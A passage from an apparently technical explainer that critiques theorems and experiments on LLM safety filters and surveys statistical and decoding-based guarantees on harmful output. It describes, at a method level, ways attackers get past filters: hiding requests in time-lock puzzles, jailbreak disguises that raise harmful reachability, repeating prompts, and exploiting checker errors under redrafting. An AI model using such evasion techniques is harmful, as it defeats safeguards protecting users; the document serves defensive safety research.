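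We can check a simple filter by hand using the dosage pair. (The pair consists of answers, but the mathematics is the same for any text that a filter rewrites.) As before, "take 5 mg" is at 0 on the line and "take 50 mg" is at 0.02, with risk $50x$ and a cut-off of 0.5. The filter folds the line at its midpoint, keeping $x$ unchanged up to 0.01 and sending any larger $x$ to $0.02 - x$. It is continuous with $K = 1$, leaves every safe point unchanged, and turns "take 50 mg" into "take 5 mg". It fails only at 0.01, where there is no text.

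The same construction works for any finite set of texts in ordinary space of any dimension, as long as none scores exactly $\tau$. Tell the filter to change nothing in the safe region or on its edge, and to replace each unsafe text with some safe one. Every unsafe text is a positive distance from the safe region, so these instructions are continuous on a closed set. Tietze's theorem, applied to one coordinate at a time, extends them to the whole space. We get a continuous, utility-preserving filter that handles every text correctly and fails only between texts. So the trilemma, even with the bridge, can't rule out a perfect filter for real prompts. (Building one is much harder, since someone has to know which prompts are unsafe.)

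Real filters also jump between outputs. A filter that always outputs actual text must do this for the same reason a decoder must, unless its output never changes. When a filter uses a learned classifier, it compares the classifier's logit with a threshold, so a tiny change in the logit can decide whether the filter rewrites the prompt. *Formal Framework*, another page on the site, argues that production filters are "effectively continuous", partly because the logit is continuous, but that continuity doesn't carry over to the filter's output.

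### What the finite version proves

Bhatt and colleagues also prove, without using topology, that on a finite set of prompts, any complete filter that preserves utility must send two different prompts to the same output.

If $u$ is an unsafe prompt, completeness makes $D(u)$ safe. The filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, so $D(D(u)) = D(u)$. The filter therefore maps both $u$ and $D(u)$ to $D(u)$, although they are different prompts, since one is unsafe and the other is safe. So a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and keeps all prompts distinct can't make any unsafe prompt safe.

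The finite result is much weaker than the continuous theorem, although *Discrete Impossibility* presents it as the same impossibility without the continuous mathematics. The continuous theorem rules out complete filters, while the finite one allows them and only requires them to merge some prompts. Any filter that replaces bad prompts with good ones already merges prompts. For example, a filter that corrects "take 50 mg" to "take 5 mg" outputs "take 5 mg" for both instructions, as intended. Bhatt and colleagues themselves describe merging as how such a defence works, not as a failure.

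A model that receives only the rewritten prompt can't determine whether the original was an attack, so an operator who wants to detect attacks has to examine prompts before filtering them. The operator could also send the model a warning through a separate channel, which the theorem doesn't cover because the filter would then output more than a prompt.

The project's code repository, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, has a broader formulation that covers any utility-preserving defence with some mechanism that prevents the set of unchanged prompts from exactly matching the safe set. But a utility-preserving defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged. If the two sets differ, some unsafe prompt must also be unchanged, so the assumption already contains the conclusion.

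### An experiment with 82 cells

Bhatt and colleagues tested the third theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a method from Munshi and colleagues. The method sorts prompts into a 25-by-25 grid by how indirectly they make their request and how much authority they claim. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both. A search program repeatedly alters prompts and keeps the most harmful one it finds for each cell. After 400 evaluations, it had filled 82 cells, 66 of which scored above the cut-off of 0.5.

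The first "filter" left every prompt unchanged, so it did not test the theorem's prediction that 66 cells would stay unsafe, although 66 did. The researchers then tried discontinuous filters that could move a cell a limited number of grid steps towards safety.

| Reach of the filter, in grid steps | Cells left unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 66 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |
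| 12 | 0 |

Bhatt and colleagues don't count the zeros as a violation, because these filters aren't continuous and don't meet the slope condition either. This is logically correct, but it also means that the theorem doesn't cover any filter in the experiment that removed every unsafe cell.

They also built a smooth filter that meets the slope condition. It moves each cell at an angle of 89.5 degrees to the direction in which risk falls fastest, so it barely reduces risk for the distance moved. The three cells that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did so, as did 65 others.

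The grid shows little evidence of a gradual boundary. The researchers classed ten cells as boundary cells, and even the closest to the cut-off scored 0.375 away from it. They expect this gap to vanish on a finer grid. However, the Lipschitz constant of 23.63 implies that the score changes by about 0.95 between some pair of neighbouring cells, if neighbours are 0.04 apart. That is close to the largest change the grid can register, so a finer grid might show a steep slope or just a jump.

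The axes are also a poor substitute for an embedding of text, because neither measures what the user is requesting. A blunt request for a cake recipe and a blunt request for a bomb recipe belong in the same corner. Prompts at the same position on the grid can therefore differ in risk, and each cell holds only the score of the worst prompt found there. The filters in the table replace one cell's score with another's without rewriting any text, so the zeros aren't evidence that a real filter could make GPT-3.5 Turbo safe.

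Munshi and colleagues did test real filters, on Llama-3-8B. With a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, 76.5% of the previously unsafe cells were still unsafe, compared with 70.0% for a paraphrasing filter and 27.3% for one that rewrites prompts according to written principles. Some of the remaining cells scored lower, and others went unfilled in the second search. This is good evidence that these filters let many attacks through.

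The paper reports that no filter violated the Lipschitz bound, with $L$ estimated at 6.75 and $K$ between 13 and 23. This is not evidence for the continuity argument, because no filter could have violated the bound. Even with $K = 13$, the bound only requires a score of at least $0.5 - 6.75 \times 13 \times 0.04$, or about −3, at one cell's width from the nearest safe cell, and harm scores are never negative.

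### What the trilemma leaves open

Bhatt and colleagues list many defences that their theorems don't rule out:

- training the model to behave safely, or changing its architecture
- blocklists, discrete classifiers and other filters that jump
- filters on the model's output
- ensembles of defences, and human review
- cut-offs that vary from prompt to prompt
- systems that can reject or redirect a prompt

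*Limitations & Counter-examples* states that discontinuous filters can be complete. Certified detectors based on random noise don't conflict with the trilemma either, since an operator can reject the prompts they flag. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which includes classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences the paper is about.

Published responses have mostly been commentary. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), an article about securing the coding tool Codex CLI, presents the trilemma as formal proof that nobody can fully solve prompt injection in AI agents. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* more accurately calls the trilemma a narrower theorem and repeats the exclusions. HOL also describes a separate argument by Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian that applies directly to text. They argue that an attacker can invent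 a context that makes a forbidden flow of information look legitimate, and that rules strict enough to stop this can also block legitimate work.

Experiments on real text, which don't assume continuity, give some support for the conflict between safety and utility that the trilemma describes. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* introduces a benchmark that separately measures whether a model resists an embedded instruction and whether it processes the instruction faithfully as data, as a translator would. The strongest defences often achieved their security by suppressing harmless text that looked like an instruction.

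Dropping continuity doesn't by itself make an impossibility proof sound. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) require a model's decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, to stay the same when someone rewrites the request without changing its meaning, for example by encoding it in base64. They are right that training covers only finitely many of the vastly more numerous versions of a request, so success on those versions doesn't guarantee success on the rest. But they conclude that the requirement must fail for some version, which doesn't follow, because a model that refuses everything meets it. In their own test, two models refused the harmful request under all five attacks, although the wording and length of their answers changed.

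*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) has a stronger argument, based on cryptography. A *time-lock puzzle* is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that a model has enough computing time to solve but a much faster filter doesn't. Assuming such puzzles exist, the paper proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof works on strings of symbols and doesn't require a distance between them. Because it constructs a particular model, it doesn't show that every chatbot can be attacked this way. The theorem also doesn't cover filters with as much computing time as the model.

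## What can be guaranteed without any smoothness?

An analyst can also bound a chatbot's risk by running it many times and counting the harmful answers. This method needs no embedding, distance or Lipschitz constant, and it works no matter how abruptly risk changes from one text to the next.

### Counting failures

Suppose an analyst draws 3,000 independent answers and finds no harmful ones. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops below 0.05 once $p$ exceeds 0.001. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.001. This is the simplest case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. With $x$ failures in $n$ answers, the upper bound is the $p$ that solves

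$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k} = 0.05.$$

Three failures in 3,000 give a bound of 0.0026. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound, so their upper bound for no failures in 3,000 is 0.0012.

With no failures in $n$ tests, the bound is about $3/n$. The covering argument needed at least $10^{20}$ tests in 10 dimensions, but here the dimension doesn't matter, because the bound covers an average instead of every prompt. Showing that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful still takes about three million answers without a failure.

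The way the analyst draws the answers determines which risk the bound covers. If all 3,000 answers are to the same prompt, the bound covers the expected risk of that prompt. If each is to a different prompt drawn at random from users' traffic, it covers the average risk over that traffic. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts don't count as 3,000 independent samples of the traffic, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The analyst also has to choose $n$ in advance, because sampling until the bound looks good will produce a misleading bound more than 5% of the time.

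A judge's errors affect the bound. If the judge catches at least half of all harmful answers, the true failure rate is at most twice the rate of flagged answers. If none of 3,000 answers is flagged, the bound on the true failure rate is therefore 0.002.

Attackers can still get harmful answers from a model with a low average failure rate. They can repeat a prompt, since a failure rate of 0.001 per answer gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts. They can also search for unusual prompts. A prompt that makes up a millionth of normal traffic and always produces an overdose would almost certainly not appear among 3,000 random prompts, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

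### Searching the tree of continuations

A sample usually contains no very rare failures, so it provides little information about how often they happen. Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful answers and add up their exact probabilities. They represent all possible answers to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. If the dosage chatbot begins with "take" with probability 0.9 and continues with "50" with probability 0.047, that path has probability $0.9 \times 0.047 = 0.042$. The program adds this to its total and doesn't need to explore that path further, because it treats every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful. The total can only grow as the search finds more paths, so at any point it is a lower bound on the risk.

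The program uses hidden states to guide its search. The researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model, average the hidden states of each group, and take the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. The program then favours beginnings that are fairly probable and whose hidden states point in that direction. If the direction is useless, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the bound is still correct because it depends only on token probabilities and the judge's verdicts.

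In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and a temperature of 0.8, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 0.049 on their probability. The search gave a lower bound of $6 \times 10^{-7}$. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound fell to $4 \times 10^{-19}$.

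The true risk at a temperature of 0.8 could therefore be anywhere between about one in 1.7 million and one in 20. A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a limit, such as one failure in ten million, but not that it meets any limit. This lower bound also depends on a crude judge, which would count a warning against the three chemicals as harmful.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, completely explore a small tree of possible response beginnings. They follow at most the two most probable tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 beginnings, and use a language model to classify each one as harmful or not. They call the total probability of the harmful beginnings *harmful reachability*. They calculate it for 100 harmful requests, first as written and then in whichever of 18 common jailbreak disguises gives the highest value.

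| Model | Harmful answers under greedy decoding | Reachability, plain request | Reachability, worst disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |

Greedy decoding makes the four models look equally safe, but Mistral assigns far more probability to harmful beginnings than the others do. The last column shows that disguising the request raised Qwen's reachability by a factor of more than 200, so a result for one wording guarantees little about another.

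These values are exact only for the small tree. The program discards every token outside the top two, and Kapoor and colleagues treat the discarded probability as unknown. If the top two tokens always cover 99% of the probability, the tree retains at least $0.99^8$, or 92%. If they cover only 90%, it retains 43%, and the remaining 57% could be entirely harmful. An upper bound would have to add this unknown share to the reachability. Most harmful answers are also longer than eight tokens, so the judge often has to predict where an answer will lead.

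Reachability predicts the share of harmful answers fairly well. For 540 combinations of request and disguise, the researchers drew 100 full answers from each model and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between reachability and the share of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73. This correlation makes reachability useful for choosing which prompts to test further, but doesn't make it a bound on the harm in finished answers.

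### Calibrating a whole system

Operators usually want to set a safety filter so that the risk stays below a target, and not merely to measure the risk afterwards. *Conformal risk control* does this using a set of calibration prompts. Suppose a chatbot has a filter with an adjustable threshold, and a stricter threshold never lets through a harmful answer that a looser one would have blocked. The operator tests the system on 999 prompts and wants at most a 1% chance of a harmful answer to the next prompt. The method picks the loosest threshold for which

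$$\frac{\text{harmful answers} + 1}{999 + 1} \le 0.01,$$

so it tolerates at most nine harmful answers.

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next prompt. If the operator already knew the results for all 1,000 prompts, they could pick the loosest threshold with at most ten failures. If the prompts are *exchangeable*, meaning every order of them is equally likely, the next prompt is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of failing at that threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. The real method counts the unknown result as a failure, so its threshold is at least as strict.

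The next prompt can be far from every calibration prompt in any embedding, as long as it comes from the same source, because this argument doesn't depend on distances between prompts. Exchangeability replaces the smoothness assumption of a covering argument, but the guarantee holds only for the average prompt. The 1% is also an average over the choice of calibration prompts, so an unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher risk.

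Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, offer a bound that allows for unlucky calibration sets. They run the complete system on $N$ prompts and score each answer with a guard model, using 1 minus the guard's probability of "safe". If the average score is $\hat r$, the true average is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than the $r$ above $\hat r$ that solves

$$\hat r \ln\frac{\hat r}{r} + (1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

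A second formula, based on the binomial distribution, sometimes gives a tighter bound, and the method uses the smaller of the two. With 500 prompts, an average score of 0.05 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.075. If every score is zero, the first formula gives the same result as counting failures. Both formulas require the calibration prompts to be independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

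The theorem's proof bounds only the average risk, although its wording suggests that the bound applies to each answer. If 5% of answers score 1, the most harmful score possible, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05. A bound of 0.075 is then correct, even though 5% of answers exceed it.

Kang and colleagues also certify several settings of a system at once. Choosing the setting with the lowest bound would favour lucky results, so they divide the permitted error among the settings. With ten settings and a total error of 5%, each gets 0.5%. Certifying a risk below 0.01 then takes about 530 prompts without a failure, compared with 300 for a single setting.

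The certified system uses a guard to check an answer while the model is writing it. When the model finishes a claim, usually at a full stop or a new line, the guard scores the text so far. If the score is too poor, the program deletes the last claim and the model rewrites it. This took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when the program stored the guard's earlier calculations. Writing ten complete answers and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds and produced higher risk scores.

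The paper also claims, incorrectly, that this rewriting gives exactly the same distribution as drawing complete answers and discarding the unsafe ones. Suppose an answer opens with claim A or claim B, each half the time, and both are safe. After A, 90% of second claims are safe, but after B only 10% are. Among complete safe answers, 90% open with A. But the program accepts either opening and then rewrites only the second claim until it passes, so only half of its answers open with A. This error doesn't affect the risk bound, because the calibration measures the answers the system actually writes.

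A more serious problem is that the bound depends on the guard. In the main experiments, the same kind of guard score both triggers the rewriting and measures the remaining risk, so any harm the guard doesn't detect is missing from both. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guard's quality. Having people label the calibration answers would solve this, but it would take far more work. Even a perfect result on one prompt for each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours would only give a bound of 0.03.

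Their test prompts included adversarial suffixes, so the certificate can cover attacks, provided future attacks come from the same distribution. An attacker who learns how the system works and changes tactics breaks that condition. Kang and colleagues list new attack strategies among the changes that could undermine the bound.

### Staying close to a trusted model

If a trusted reference model almost never writes a harmful text, an operator can limit how much more often another model writes it. Let $P$ be the deployed distribution and $Q$ the reference. If $P(y) \le e^K Q(y)$ for every text $y$, then adding up the texts in any event $E$ gives

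$$P(E) \le e^K\, Q(E).$$

With $K = 2$, no event is more than about 7.4 times as likely under the deployed model as under the reference. If the reference gives an overdose with probability 0.0001, the deployed model gives one with probability at most 0.00074. This limit stays useful for rare harms, unlike the total variation bound.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, enforce this kind of limit one token at a time. Their aim is to stop models from copying copyrighted books. The reference is a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and the other is a more capable model that may have memorised protected text. At step $t$, the program may make a token at most $e^{k_t}$ times as likely as the reference does. It uses

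$$p(i) = \min\big(c\, p_{\text{risky}}(i),\; e^{k_t}\, p_{\text{safe}}(i)\big),$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives "50" a probability of 0.01 and the capable model gives it 0.30. With $k_t = 1$, the cap is 0.027, and "5" gets the remaining 0.973. The ratios multiply along the text, so if the $k_t$ add up to at most $K$, the whole text satisfies the limit.

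This ratio limit is an alternative version of the method, whose main version limits only the KL divergence, an average that allows a few texts to become vastly more likely. With $K = 2$ and a reference probability of 0.0001, a KL limit allows an event's probability to rise to about 0.28, nearly 400 times the maximum under the ratio version. He and colleagues prefer the average because copyright cases depend on substantial similarity and not on a single likely token. The ratio version is the better choice for overdoses.

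The experiments used budgets much larger than 2. The smallest was 0.1 per token over 200 tokens, for a total of $K = 20$, which makes the factor $e^K$ about 485 million. A limit that loose constrains the probability of an overdose only if the reference gives it a probability below about two in a billion. It can still prevent copying, because a long passage contains many tokens that the reference would be unlikely to choose. If the reference gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.05, then even with $K = 20$ the chance of reproducing the passage is below $10^{-120}$.

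The main version also worked well in practice when it paired a 1.8-billion-parameter reference model with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At the best setting that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, evidence supported 53% of the claims in its biographies, compared with 44% for the best competing method and 9% for the reference model alone. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama 3.1 alone.

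A suitable reference can be hard to find, as that 9% shows. A model that is safe from copying because of its training data may be very unreliable about doses, and a ratio limit then gives no useful protection against overdoses. Someone also has to measure the reference's failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that it is at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000 answers without a failure. The result then covers every model that stays within the ratio limit on the same prompts.

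The ratio limit holds for every prompt, including an attacker's, because the program enforces it on each one. But the figure of 0.0001 applies only to the prompts used to measure it. If an attack makes the reference write an overdose half the time, the limit of 7.4 times that probability is 3.7, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Removing dangerous tokens in advance

A filter can also block a dangerous token before the model writes it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) defines the *value* $V$ of a partial answer as the probability that the model will finish it safely. The filter allows only tokens that keep the value at or above a threshold $c$, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities. In the dosage chatbot example, following "take" with "5" gives a value of 1 and following it with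 "50" gives a value of 0, so any threshold between 0 and 1 removes the overdose. The filter works even when the value jumps from one token to the next.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the values are exact, filtering never makes an answer less likely to be safe. The value before a token is the average of the values after it, and removing the lowest values can't lower that average. They also prove that the probability of a safe answer stays at or above $c$. Exact values would give an even stronger guarantee. A finished answer has a value of either 0 or 1, so the filter would block every unsafe one. The model also wouldn't get stuck partway, because if the current value is at least $c$, at least one next token must also have a value of at least $c$.

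In practice, a small neural network, trained on the verdicts of an automated judge, estimates the values from the model's hidden states. With these estimates, none of the safety guarantees hold. The researchers use conformal risk control to choose the threshold, but this controls only the share of *safe* answers that the filter alters. If the network gave every partial answer a value of 1, the filter would never alter anything, so it would satisfy this guarantee while letting every overdose through.

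Exact values also give a bound on the share of safe answers that the filter would alter. Suppose 90% of answers to a prompt are safe and $c = 0.5$. Among answers whose value ever falls below 0.5, at least half end up unsafe. Only 10% of all answers are unsafe, so at most 20% can ever fall below 0.5. At most 10% can do so and still end safely, which is at most about 11% of the safe answers. For any one prompt, the bound is $\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a safe answer.

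The filter did make answers safer in tests on three collections of prompts, as scored by an automated judge.

| Collection | Safe without filter | Safe with filter | Permitted share of safe answers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 65% |

The settings that produced these gains let the filter alter a large share of answers that were already safe, although an altered answer may differ only slightly in meaning. The same model supplied the training labels and the final scores, so the figures could overstate the improvement. If none of the tokens the program draws at a step passes the filter, the program uses the one with the highest estimated value. An operator who wanted a firmer guarantee could have the program refuse to answer instead.

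### Rejecting finished texts

The strongest guarantee in this group comes from checking the finished text. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) draws complete texts until one passes a yes-or-no checker, and returns only that text. Every text the user receives has therefore passed the check, even if an attacker wrote the prompt. This guarantee doesn't depend on any sample or confidence level. Training alone can't provide it, because the softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

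If the drafts come from the original model $a$, the returned texts follow the distribution

$$g(y) = \frac{a(y)\, b(y)}{\sum_{y'} a(y')\, b(y')},$$

where $b(y)$ is 1 if the checker accepts $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is the distribution that Kang and colleagues' system was supposed to produce. Among all distributions over acceptable texts, it has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, so it keeps as much of the model's behaviour as the constraint allows.

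If the checker accepts one draft in 1,000, the program needs 1,000 drafts on average. Kim and colleagues reduce this cost by training a second model $a'$ to write drafts that are more likely to pass. The returned texts then follow a slightly different distribution $g'$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, a') = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g') - \ln(\text{acceptance rate}).$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so bringing $a'$ closer to $g$ limits both the distortion and the number of drafts. In tests of the method on required words and on stories that must end happily, every returned text passed its checker, but none of the tests involved a safety constraint.

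The checker has to recognise harm, and redrafting until it accepts a text makes its mistakes more common among the texts returned. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt for which 99.9% of drafts are harmful, and the checker accepts every safe draft but also 1% of harmful ones. Of every 100,000 drafts, it accepts 999 harmful ones and 100 safe ones, so about 91% of the texts it returns are harmful. Refusing after a few rejected drafts reduces this risk. With at most three drafts, the chance of returning a harmful text is below 3%.

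A program that checks every dose in a model's output against a table makes no random errors, and no prompt can make it accept "50 mg" when the table lists 5 mg. But it guarantees only the property it checks. It could miss "fifty milligrams", or an instruction to take the right dose ten times.

### What a valid smoothness assumption would add

A proven Lipschitz constant would extend these results to prompts that nobody has sampled. If 3,000 answers to one prompt give a risk bound of 0.001 and $L = 2$, the covering argument shows that every prompt within a distance of 0.05 has a risk of at most $0.001 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.101$, even if an attacker chooses the prompt. Without the constant, getting the 0.001 bound for each rewording requires another 3,000 answers.

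A smoothness constant would also let an operator use the Wasserstein distance to adjust the bound when every user's prompt changes slightly. Without it, the operator has to draw 3,000 new answers from the changed traffic, and the old bound doesn't apply in the meantime.
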